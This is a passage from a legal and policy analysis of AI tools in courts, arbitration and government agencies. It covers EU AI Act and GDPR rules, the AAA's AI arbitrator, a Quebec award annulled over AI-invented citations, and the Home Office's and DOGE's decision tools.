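The university might reply that the pilot is still pure research under Article 2(6), which has no such sentence about real-world tests. That argument is weak if the judge may rely on the forecast, because the forecast then helps to decide a case as well as answer a research question. The argument is stronger if the court seals each forecast until after the ruling, as court staff in Dane County in effect did for half the arrests. The Act has no explicit rule for sealed forecasts.

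Article 60 sets the conditions for a real-world test of a high-risk system outside a regulator's own supervised programme. The university must submit a plan to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the university may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires an express answer. The test may last up to six months and may be extended once by up to six more. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard every prediction.

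Participants must also give informed consent and may withdraw without penalty. The JudgeGPT researchers mention consent only from the judges, but under Article 60 a court would probably have to ask Maria too, because the Act protects any "natural person who participates" in the test, and her home depends on the result. Her consent may not be freely given if the judge about to rule on her eviction asks for it. A clerk could ask her before the court assigns the case and, if she refuses, send the case to a judge who isn't using the tool.

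### Which court tools are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Point 8(a) covers systems intended for use by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to help research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 61*, a copy of the Act's explanatory note on courts, identifies the risks as bias, error and opacity. Point 8(a) does not cover a service like Garfield's, which works for one of the parties.

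Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must do at least one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a human has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
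- prepare for an assessment that somebody else will make.

The law firm Cuatrecasas points out that no system profiling people can use these exceptions. Scoring how likely Maria is to fall into arrears again would be profiling, so a listed tool that did so would always be high-risk.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, runs a help site called the AI Act Service Desk, which applies these tests to court software. The table summarises some of the examples in the site's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*.

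| What the tool does | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment from the facts and submissions | Yes | It helps to interpret facts and apply the law |
| Analyses the facts, then suggests which precedents apply and how | Yes | It influences the decision |
| Searches case law by keyword | No | It is only a search engine |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence | No | It organises facts without evaluating them |
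| Sorts new claims by type | No | The task is narrow or preparatory |
| Improves the style of a finished judgment | No | A human has already done the work |
| Checks a judge's draft for facts it does not address | No | A human has already done the work |

One of the Commission's examples resembles the university's predictor. That system extracts facts from repetitive claims, finds similar cases and uses their outcomes to suggest text for the decision. The Commission treats the whole system as high-risk, even though the fact extraction would be exempt as a separate product. The predictor is therefore probably high-risk from the start of the pilot, and the drafting version certainly is.

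The Commission's view of chronologies is hard to accept. Under it, the tool that reduces Maria's four texts to "tenant raised maintenance issues" would apparently need no high-risk safeguards. Yet choosing which events belong in a chronology and how to describe them requires a judgment about relevance. The Commission does say that a tool might be treated differently if it summarised or selected the key arguments from a transcript. It should apply the same reasoning to chronologies that paraphrase the evidence. A list of dates with a link to each original message would deserve the exemption.

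The exemption for checking a judge's draft is more sensible. After the judge has formed her own view, such a tool could alert her that her draft does not mention the texts. The Commission's conditions are that the tool must not assess credibility or suggest how to answer a factual question. The third exception in Article 6(3) might also cover a system like the one Chen and colleagues proposed for reviewing Chinese court sentences, if reviewers really examined each case it flagged.

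Human review does not remove a system from the high-risk class, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's account of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A court could not avoid the rules because a judge signs every draft. The guidelines may change, but this point follows from the Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

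Providers decide for themselves whether an exception applies. They must document their assessment and register the system in an EU database. The omnibus shortened the database entry, so it no longer includes a summary of the provider's grounds. Outsiders can see which exception the provider has claimed, but only the authorities can demand the assessment.

The largest gap in the rules concerns ordinary chatbots. In June 2024 a Dutch court, the Rechtbank Gelderland, acknowledged using ChatGPT to estimate the lifespan of solar panels and the price of electricity when it assessed damages. *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making* reports that scholars criticised the court for relying on a source that nobody could check. The high-risk list depends on a system's intended purpose, and OpenAI did not build ChatGPT for judges. A court that officially adopted a chatbot for legal analysis might become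 its provider, but an individual judge who uses one is unlikely to see herself as a provider.

### What the judge must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14*, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system.

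The article lists these abilities but sets no standard for how well or how often people must use them. Even if a drafting tool had clear instructions and a button to discard each draft, judges could still sign everything it wrote.

The article also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that awareness is enough. They argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias, and ask whether the law should regulate the risk directly. The Wisconsin court's cautions about COMPAS had the same weakness, since they also relied on awareness. A rule requiring the judge to record her provisional view before opening the draft would be easier to check.

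Article 14 of the Act requires two people to verify a result only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Maria's judge would therefore not need a second person to verify the AI's output. *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making* overstates the protection when it claims that the Act forbids any decision based solely on AI output without separate human verification.

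Article 26 requires the court, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. The court must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell Maria that it is using a high-risk system to help decide her case. Article 27 also requires a public body to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using most such systems, and the assessment must cover how human oversight will work.

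The notice and the logs would help Maria more than a warning on the judge's screen, because they would give her something to contest. Keeping the logs for six months may not be enough, since an appeal can easily take longer. If the chronology stayed outside the high-risk class, she would get neither the notice nor the logs for it.

Article 86 adds a right to an explanation. If a court bases a decision with legal effects on the output of a high-risk system, and the person affected considers that the decision harms her fundamental rights, she can require the court to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A judgment with reasons may already explain those elements, but judgments rarely describe the software.

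### What applies in December 2026

Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the omnibus postponed them in late July.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR rule on solely automated decisions | In force since May 2018 |
| AI Act's research exemptions and prohibited practices | In force since February 2025 |
| Duty to support staff's knowledge of AI (Article 4) | In force since February 2025, weaker since July 2026 |
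| Conditions for real-world testing (Article 60) | In force since August 2026 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | Formally in force since August 2026 |
| High-risk list and its exceptions (Article 6, Annex III) | From 2 December 2027 |
| Design for oversight (Article 14) | From 2 December 2027 |
| Deployer's duties and impact assessment (Articles 26 and 27) | From 2 December 2027 |
| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |

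It is unclear whether anyone can yet claim the right to an explanation under Article 86. The omnibus left that article unchanged but postponed Article 6, which determines what counts as a high-risk system. A court could therefore hold that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027, and that nobody can claim an explanation until then. A litigant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III. The wording gives this argument some support, but basing an appeal on it would be risky.

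The delay may also discourage courts from testing a predictor before they adopt it, when the rules should encourage them to. If Article 60 already applies in full, a court needs an approved plan and the participants' consent to test a predictor, but a court that adopts the same predictor without testing it has none of the high-risk duties until December 2027. If the predictor is already in service by then, the court probably has until August 2030, unless the design changes significantly.

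Under the omnibus, the transitional rule depends on when the first unit of a type and model went on the market or into service. If one court adopted a drafting tool in November 2027, others could apparently buy the same tool in 2029 and still benefit from the 2030 deadline. A private arbitration service might never have to bring an unchanged older system into line, because the 2030 deadline covers only systems intended for public authorities. Language models change often, though, so much will depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change in design.

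The official reason for the delay is that companies lacked technical standards and countries had not set up their regulators. Companies did lack standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. A provider that meets such a standard is legally presumed to comply. Without one for human oversight, each provider has to guess what "effectively overseen" means.

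Unlike critics of the omnibus who want more protection, Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo considers the amendments more cosmetic than real because they delayed these demands without reducing them. The complaint has some force for courts. A small court that cannot afford the paperwork might give up a useful drafting tool, and litigants would wait longer as a result. But the duties to log, notify and assign competent people are a small burden compared with the harm of a wrongful eviction. The delay also doesn't help a court that wants to know which tools it can safely buy now.

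### SCHUFA and the nominal human

Until the high-risk rules start, the GDPR offers the main protection against human oversight that is only nominal. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects or affects them similarly seriously. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. Criminal courts come under a separate directive with a similar rule.

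For years, companies could argue that any human step took a decision outside Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay their debts and sold these scores to banks. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only a general description, citing trade secrecy. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

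In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that division of labour. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The judges were also worried that if only the bank made a decision, applicants could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, but only from the bank, which did not.

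A bank employee who clicks "refuse" therefore does not make the arrangement lawful. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sold eviction scores to courts. If judges ordered eviction almost every time the score reached 8, the score could count as the decision and the hearing as a formality. Neither a contract nor consent would justify that, so the state would need a law authorising automated eviction decisions, with safeguards. A nominal judge would therefore make the court's position worse, because the court would be breaking the rule it had appointed her to satisfy.

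The ruling does not define "draws strongly", and a high rate of agreement with a tool does not prove that judges draw strongly on it. Suppose that judges in each of two courts follow a tool's recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. A trial that hides the recommendations shows that judges in the first court would have reached the same result without the tool in 94 per cent of cases, and judges in the second in 60 per cent. Only the second court's judges depend heavily on the tool, and Maria could not tell which court she was in without data from a trial like the one in Dane County. A court would have to collect such data to show that its judges really decide.

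The analogy with *SCHUFA* is limited because that case concerned a score that one organisation sold to another, and the gap in protection arose partly from that separation. If a court runs its own predictor, Maria can direct all her questions to the court. But a judge can approve an internal score without scrutiny as easily as a purchased one, and Article 22 would lose much of its purpose if an organisation could avoid it by buying the software outright. The argument also seems to cover draft judgments that judges nearly always sign unchanged.

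Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act bans machine judges outright. *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making* concludes that the European framework firmly excludes them, and some strong official statements support that view. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, insisted in 2020 that a human must always make a court decision. Recital 61 of the AI Act likewise describes final decision-making as a human activity. But neither the Council's conclusions nor the recital is binding, and Article 22 of the GDPR lets a country authorise automated decisions by law. The right to a fair trial and national constitutions are firmer barriers. Lithuania's constitution, for example, reserves the administration of justice to the courts.

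### An explanation that the person can use

Even if Article 22 applies, Maria needs to understand the score before she can challenge it. The Court of Justice dealt with this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's finances as too weak. The customer asked for the logic behind the assessment, and Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy.

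The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. A complex formula or a detailed description of every computing step would not be enough. The court suggested that telling a person how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

For Maria, such an explanation might be that her score would have been 5 instead of 8 if she had been two months in arrears instead of three. If she then asked what the score would have been if the boiler had worked, and the answer was still 8, she would know that the tool had ignored her main argument. To answer her, the provider would have to change the input and run the system again, which is the test that the NyayaRAG paper does not include.

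The court ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court handling the complaint, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to know. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. In Wisconsin, by contrast, judges upheld Eric Loomis's sentence without knowing how COMPAS weighs its factors.

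The GDPR guarantees information about the logic only for the automated decisions that Article 22 covers. If Maria's judge genuinely considers the score and then makes up her own mind, Maria may lose her right to know how the score was produced. Article 86 of the AI Act should fill part of this gap, because it covers decisions that humans make on the basis of a high-risk system's output. But it requires an explanation of the system's role, which may not include how the system used her data.

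### Whether judges should oversee their own tools

The AI Act leaves each court to choose its overseers, and the obvious candidates are the judges who use the tool. *Judges-in-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) examines the professional duties, skills, motivations and biases that judges bring to reviewing each output. It concludes that overseeing these systems is too big a task for judges alone, and proposes that they remain involved in another way.

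The text of Article 14 supports that conclusion. Overseers are expected to monitor a system and detect unexpected performance. Maria's judge knows the law, so she can tell whether a draft misstates the law on repairs, but she cannot tell from single cases whether the predictor overestimates the risk of arrears in one district. Her duty to the parties also leaves her little time to study the tool.

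The judge may also have a motive not to report the tool's errors. If she discovers that it has been wrong about tenants for a year, reporting this would cast doubt on her own rulings from that year. Most judges would probably report it anyway, but a good system should not depend on people exposing their own mistakes. Whatever Article 14 allows her to do in a single case, she also might not be free to stop using a tool that the ministry had bought for every court in the country.

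*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026), a paper from Tilburg University, proposes dedicated oversight bodies. It argues that responsibility should not rest solely with judges, because they may lack full control over the systems. Through these bodies, people would both help decide how the systems work and review what they do. The paper also repeats a wider criticism that nominal oversight can make indiscriminate use of AI look legitimate.

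Unlike Maria's judge, such a body could plant errors in closed files to see how many judges notice them, compare outcomes between districts, and withdraw a tool that fails. It would resemble the institutional oversight that Green proposed for government algorithms, except that judges, unlike most officials, have constitutional protection from being told what to decide.

The main objection rests on that protection. Whoever approves a tool helps decide which precedents judges see first and what a draft looks like. If the justice ministry appoints the body, the government gains influence over cases in which it may be a party. Even a well-meaning body could pressure judges by publishing how often each one departs from the tool's recommendations, because a judge who wants promotion might start to follow them.

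Under the AI Act, market surveillance must not affect judges' independence or interfere with their judicial work. The omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of many systems built on general-purpose models but left court tools with national authorities. The GDPR bars data protection authorities from supervising courts acting in their judicial capacity. In C-245/20, decided in 2022, the Court of Justice interpreted that phrase broadly enough to include a court giving journalists access to case documents. A regulator that wanted to inspect a judge's drafting tool could expect a similar argument that using the tool is part of the court's judicial work.

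Testing a product on closed cases does not threaten judicial independence, because it does not affect a judge's decision. The concern is valid only when the test records what individual judges do in live cases. The body should therefore receive figures for whole courts, with judges' names removed, and leave the review of individual rulings to the appeal courts.

The GDPR's recitals suggest that specific bodies within the judicial system could supervise how courts handle personal data, and a similar body could oversee their use of AI. If only judges sat on it, as under India's draft regulations, the judiciary would be auditing its own choices. Adding statisticians and lawyers for tenants and defendants, and requiring the body to publish its test results, would reduce that risk without giving the government a majority.

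Even a good oversight body would not give Maria a remedy. Under the AI Act, she can complain to the market surveillance authority, but each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined. The Act also has no rule on what happens to an eviction order if the court used a high-risk tool without competent oversight. She would have to appeal under national law and persuade the appeal court that a failure of oversight made her hearing unfair.

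## The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The EU's list of high-risk uses also covers tools for arbitration, in which both sides of a dispute agree to let a private person decide it. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which has run such cases for nearly a century, began offering an "AI arbitrator". It analyses the claims and drafts the decision, called an award, for a human arbitrator to review and sign. The service does in live cases roughly what NyayaRAG did with closed ones. It was first offered for two-party construction disputes that could be decided from documents without witnesses, and in 2026 the association extended it to other commercial disputes.

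### From filing to award

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant files online and pays $2,500, which covers the association's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The other side has ten business days to agree. If it refuses, the claimant gets the money back. The case then goes to the ordinary procedure if the parties' contract already requires AAA arbitration.

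The claimant then has ten business days to submit arguments and evidence, the respondent has ten to answer, and the claimant has ten more to reply. The software summarises the submissions, and the parties comment on the summaries. The software also picks the human arbitrator from the association's roster, but a party who objects, for example because of bias, gets a replacement.

According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the software next summarises the key issues for the arbitrator to edit. It then analyses the issues, takes the arbitrator's feedback and drafts an award. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. After that, the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

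The American Arbitration Association tells customers on its web page that the software doesn't decide cases on its own, and its *Digital Dispute Resolution Center — Additional Terms of Use* (2025) call the output "informational". But under the rules, both parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", and the terms of use give the rules priority on procedure. "Preliminary decision" is the more accurate label because the draft becomes binding if the arbitrator signs it unchanged.

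The terms of use also warn that the output is not legal advice and may be incorrect, incomplete, outdated or biased. Research prototypes carry similar warnings. Nigam and colleagues attached theirs to a system they did not intend for live cases, whereas customers of the AI arbitrator must accept the warning before their case can start.

### What the parties can check

The parties and the arbitrator do not see the same material.

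| Material | Parties | Human arbitrator |
|---|---|---|
| AI summaries of claims, evidence and legal authorities | See and comment | Sees, with the parties' comments |
| AI timeline and case summary | See and comment | Sees, with the parties' comments |
| AI analysis of the key issues | Do not see | Sees and gives feedback |
| Draft award | Do not see | Approves, edits or rewrites |
| Final award | See | Signs |

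Letting the parties check the summaries is the best feature of the design. They have as much reason as anyone to read the summaries closely, and they can put back what the software left out. Maria could not have done this because she would not have seen the chronology in her case.

An accurate summary can still lead to a bad decision. Suppose a contract requires written notice of extra work within 14 days, and a builder sent an email on day 10. The software might summarise the email correctly but wrongly decide that an email does not count as written notice. The builder would have approved the summary and would learn of the mistake only from the final award, when only arithmetic and typing errors can be corrected.

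There is a case for keeping the draft private. Judges do not show the parties their clerks' memos, and a party who saw an unfavourable draft would contest it line by line, which would use up much of the saving. The association could still show both sides the analysis of the issues, without revealing which side wins in the software's draft, and give each side two days and one page to respond before the arbitrator decides.

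### Speed, cost and the missing error rate

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator*, the software was trained on more than 1,500 construction awards, and experts then labelled examples to refine it. Mayer Brown (2025) quotes a speaker from the association describing the system as "designed to replicate a human judgment", but how well it does so is not public.

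The published results concern time and money. In October 2025, the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* reported "early testing" in which cases finished 20 to 25 per cent faster and cost at least 35 per cent less. The service launched three weeks later, so these figures cannot have come from its live cases. On its current web page, the association calls the same figures "early results". Even if live cases have since confirmed them, the savings might not extend to other disputes, because both sides must opt in, and parties who agree on the procedure may have simpler disputes than those who don't.

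The same page lists five prizes and a nomination for a sixth, but not the number of cases decided or the share of drafts that arbitrators changed. The law firm Travers Smith suggested that parties would be interested to know whether human review had confirmed or overturned the AI's decisions. The association says elsewhere, in *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, that it continuously monitors performance, so it presumably has some of these figures. (Its terms of use state that it does not monitor the output in real time, which is compatible with checking results later.)

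*The AI Arbitrator*, an essay on the association's website, acknowledges that it is unclear which disputes AI can decide and argues that the only way to find out is "by trying". But the association could also test the software on closed cases. It could run 200 decided files that were not in the training data through the software, and pay two arbitrators to decide each file separately without its help. If the arbitrators named the same winner in 88 per cent of the files and the software agreed with each of them about as often, its drafts would be hard to fault on consistency. If it agreed with them in only 70 per cent, customers should know that before they opt in.

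In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) also launched a Resolution Simulator, which uses the AI arbitrator's reasoning to give one party to a construction dispute a simulated decision. This could persuade someone with a weak case to settle. It could also let a party test different versions of its arguments and file the one that does best in the simulation. An opponent who hadn't paid for the simulator would be at a disadvantage, and the human arbitrator would have no way of knowing that the other party had used it.

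### How far agreement goes

Arbitrators get their power from the parties' agreement. People who choose arbitration commonly give up a public hearing and an appeal, and the winner can still ask a court to enforce the award. The parties can therefore agree to use AI help that a court could not impose on them, since litigants in court may have a right to a human judge. Milo (2026) argues in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* that parties can agree to a more substantive role for AI as long as there is transparency and informed consent.

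This argument works well for two companies that choose the service after a dispute has begun. A subcontractor with an unpaid invoice for $30,000 may sensibly prefer a cheap decision within a few months to a slower one that costs more than the invoice. The rules help by letting the respondent refuse without penalty. But consent is less informed than it looks when customers can compare prices and deadlines without knowing the error rates.

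The argument is much weaker if one side wrote the contract. Travers Smith named insurance and consumer contracts among the likely areas for expansion, and in both the customer usually signs the company's standard terms. Suppose the service expanded to tenancies, and Maria's lease contained a clause accepting the AI rules. She would have signed because she needed somewhere to live, and her landlord would not have renegotiated the clause.

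Under the current rules, a respondent can apparently refuse the AI when the dispute arises, even if the contract requires AAA arbitration. It is less clear whether a respondent could refuse if the contract named the AI rules themselves, because another provision lets parties agree to them in advance. Only the association may interpret its rules, and it earns fees from the service. Even if the association let Maria refuse, she might still have to go through ordinary arbitration. If she accepted the AI and wanted compensation for the months without heating, she would have to pay $2,500 to file a counterclaim under the current rules.

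Consent to an AI decision should therefore count only if the person gives it after the dispute arises and can refuse without losing anything. The association's opt-in comes close to this for businesses. The association should state plainly that no earlier clause overrides the opt-in.

### The annulled award in Quebec

A Quebec court has dealt with an arbitration in which the parties had not agreed to the use of AI. In August 2025, the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, ruled for a Montreal health authority against an association of residential care providers and a care centre, holding that a contractual limitation was valid. Gluckstein's *An Algorithm Is Not an Arbitrator* recounts that when the losing side's lawyers checked the sources he cited, three case citations led to unrelated judgments. The award's other citations appeared only in his summaries of the parties' arguments, so no genuine legal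 authority supported his own reasoning.

On 22 April 2026, in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award. Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026) reports that the judge gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. The annulment was the first publicly reported because of AI-generated reasoning, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI, Consistent with* (2026).

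The judge started from an old principle that whoever decides a case must hear it. Barry Sookman (2026), who published translated extracts, explains that letting a language model effectively decide the case and write the reasons breaches this principle. According to Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, the court asked whether the arbitrator had respected the procedure the parties chose. The court did not ban arbitrators from using AI, but it held arbitrators and judges to stricter duties than lawyers, because a decision's legitimacy depends on the decision-maker's own reasons.

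Invented citations alone are weak evidence of delegation to AI, but the inference was stronger here because the false authorities were central to the reasoning, which had no other support. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could tell that an arbitrator had relied too much on AI if there were no hallucinations. That question matters for the association's software because it draws on a defined collection of legal material and should therefore invent fewer cases.

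Parties who use the AI arbitrator agree to a machine-written draft, so the draft alone would not breach their chosen procedure. But they also agree to have a human arbitrator review, validate and finalise it. If that person signed without reading the evidence, the Quebec reasoning would favour annulment, because the parties would not have received the human review they agreed to.

### The arbitrator's own judgment

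A South African case about a human assistant provides a test that does not depend on finding invented law. In 1999 Peter Reynolds, an attorney with about forty years' experience, arbitrated a dispute over the sale of a business. His assistant, Dario Milo, who now writes about AI in the courts, took notes, did research, discussed the merits with Reynolds and wrote the first draft of the award. The sellers, who had lost their claim, discovered this from the itemised fees and asked the courts to set the award aside.

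In *Total Support Management v Diversified Health Systems* (2002), South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal refused to set aside an award that the arbitrator's assistant had helped write. The court said an arbitrator may use an assistant, especially if the parties agree, but the assistant may never take over the decision. The question is whether the arbitrator "exercised his own judgment". Reynolds, the arbitrator, had told his assistant, Milo, his views and the result he intended before Milo started writing. Reynolds then spent 15 hours considering, discussing and redrafting the text, and nobody contradicted his account.

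The AI arbitrator reverses that order, because the software analyses the issues first and the human responds. An arbitrator who reads the exhibits and independently reaches the same conclusion could pass the test without changing a word of the draft, but one affected by automation bias would also sign it unchanged. It would be easier to tell the two apart if arbitrators recorded a provisional view before seeing the draft, as a judge could before opening a draft judgment.

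Arbitrators are also likely to spend much less time on a case than Reynolds did. Even if the whole $2,500 fee went to the arbitrator, 15 hours of work would earn about $167 an hour, and the association keeps part of the fee. His case had five witnesses, and a case decided on documents needs less time, but a low fixed fee still gives the arbitrator a reason to accept the draft.

Reynolds's fee records first cast suspicion on him and then supported his account. Parties who use the AI arbitrator pay a flat fee, so they get no such record. They also agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify in any related lawsuit, and not to hold either liable. They may request copies of case documents, but the association decides which are confidential. Arbitrators are commonly protected from lawsuits because losing parties could otherwise harass them. But this protection is in tension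 with the association's promise that "the decision—and accountability—stays human". A log of which exhibits the human arbitrator opened and what she changed would serve the same purpose as Reynolds's fee records if it were available to a court hearing a challenge.

The South African judges also found that Reynolds had made a serious mistake by treating one condition in the contract as no longer in dispute. Without that mistake, the sellers would presumably have received about 1.8 million rand in interest. The award stood anyway, because an honest mistake is not misconduct. American courts also rarely set aside awards for legal errors. Parties who choose an arbitrator accept the risk that the arbitrator will be wrong, but under the same rule an award would also stand if the software made the mistake and the arbitrator missed it. The arbitrator's review is usually the last chance to correct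 such a mistake.

### California's ban on delegation

California's SB 574 became law on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It forbids arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. It also forbids them from relying on AI-generated information from outside the case record without first telling the parties and, as far as practical, letting them comment.

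It is uncertain whether this bans the AI arbitrator. Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* argued that an earlier version of the bill would have kept California-based cases from using it. The association's own rules support that reading, since they refer to a "preliminary decision", which sounds very much like part of a decision-making process. But the law restricts what an arbitrator delegates, and here the parties and the association give the software its role before the arbitrator has the case. The arbitrator can also reject everything the software wrote.

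The bill's history does not settle the matter. ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification* reports that in August a committee removed a ban on delegating tasks that could influence decisions and a requirement that AI not replace the arbitrator's independent analysis. The legislators may have wanted to allow tools that draft and analyse, or they may have thought the remaining sentence already covered the deleted provisions. The committee also cut the statement that arbitrators assume responsibility for all aspects of an award.

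The enacted section makes no exception for parties who consent, whereas the South African court would let them agree to some delegation. The section also does not specify what happens to an award if the arbitrator breaks the rule. The losing party would have to persuade a court that the breach fits an existing ground for setting an award aside, and the winner would reply that both parties had asked for the AI. The association could avoid most of this argument in California by having the arbitrator decide each issue before the software drafts anything.

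## Government agencies, immigration enforcement and the rewriting of rules

Both sides must agree before the American Arbitration Association's software analyses their dispute. People who deal with a government agency rarely get that choice, and many don't know software is involved. Agencies also write and repeal the rules that courts later apply, so software used in that work can affect people who aren't involved in any case.

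### How the Home Office picks immigration cases

The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). The campaign group Privacy International reports in *Automating the hostile environment* that it spent a year making freedom of information requests before it learned much about the tool. The *Decision notice* (2024) from the ICO, Britain's information regulator, gives a detailed official account of the tool in ruling on one person's request for the documents.

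IPIC uses "business rules". Each rule includes or excludes cases that meet certain conditions, then recommends the next action to consider for those that remain. The tool puts the list in order of priority, and managers can narrow it. A caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation. If one is accepted, staff must still enter the action in the main casework system to carry it out.

The Home Office told the regulator that IPIC is not trained on data, does no profiling and does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail. It also said that staff do not use the tool to decide on removal directions. Privacy International describes it as recommending migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action. These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because choosing whose file an enforcement officer opens next does not decide that person's case but helps determine who faces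 enforcement this month. Caseworkers do not review the cases that a rule leaves out, so no human checks whether a case was wrongly excluded.

### The cost of saying no

The Guardian reported in November 2024 that, according to IPIC's training manuals, officials who reject a recommendation have to tick boxes and write an explanation, while those who accept one click a button and confirm that the other systems are up to date.

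In an invented example, a caseworker gets 60 recommendations a day from a tool, 12 of them wrong, and must explain each rejection in writing. An explanation takes six minutes to write, and an accepted action takes one minute to enter. Rejecting the 12 wrong recommendations would take 72 minutes and accepting them would take 12, so she saves an hour by accepting the tool's mistakes. Only a rejection leaves a written explanation that her manager can criticise. She will probably still reject the obvious errors. The rule matters most when she is unsure, which is when a second opinion is most useful.

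The Home Office told the regulator that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them, and has a person review every recommendation where a decision would affect an irregular migrant. The lack of targets counts in its favour, since a target for acceptances would be much worse than a form. But staff still have to complete the same form, and the best evidence would be how often caseworkers reject recommendations and how often they are right to do so. The Home Office also checks a random sample from its data and rules each year, which can reveal a faulty rule but apparently not a caseworker who accepts recommendations without reading them.

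Requiring caseworkers to give reasons for rejecting recommendations also helps designers see where a rule goes wrong, and it restrains officials who might override the rule out of prejudice, as some Virginia judges may have done with risk scores. The Home Office could keep those benefits and reduce the bias towards accepting recommendations by also requiring reasons for a random tenth of acceptances, selected after the caseworker has decided.

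The regulator let the Home Office withhold parts of the documents because migrants might use them to make their cases a low priority. The requester objected that knowing what the tool recommends does not reveal how it reaches a recommendation. The regulator's decision is defensible for the filters themselves, but it would not justify withholding a national rejection rate, because publishing that rate would not help anyone avoid enforcement. If the rate were close to zero, lawyers could argue, as in *SCHUFA*, that the recommendation is in effect the decision, although that ruling does not bind British courts.

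Newer Home Office tools affect the substance of asylum claims more directly. Open Rights Group's *Digital Privacy* describes one that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise asylum interviews and another that answers questions about country policy documents. The Home Office finished rolling out the policy tool in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026. The group argues that both could be unlawful, partly because they can omit facts that matter to the decision, as the chronology could in Maria's case.

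### A tool for deleting regulations

In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative, built a tool to find federal regulations for repeal. In a presentation dated 1 July, DOGE set out a plan to analyse about 200,000 regulations and estimated that about 100,000 could be repealed, according to the Washington Post report quoted in The Jackpot's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations*.

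DOGE's instructions to staff at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) are now public in HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026). A language model processed each section of a regulation alongside the statutes that authorise it and labelled the section as required by law or not. Staff then reviewed the results in a spreadsheet. Under the instructions, the proposed deletions were "the default case", and how much reviewers had to write depended on their answer.

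| Model's finding | Reviewer's answer | Explanation required | Next task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law does not require the section | Agree and delete | None | None |
| Law does not require the section | Disagree and keep | 3 to 4 sentences | Look for parts to delete |
| Law requires the section | Agree and keep | None | Look for parts to delete |
| Law requires the section | Disagree and delete | About 1 sentence | None |

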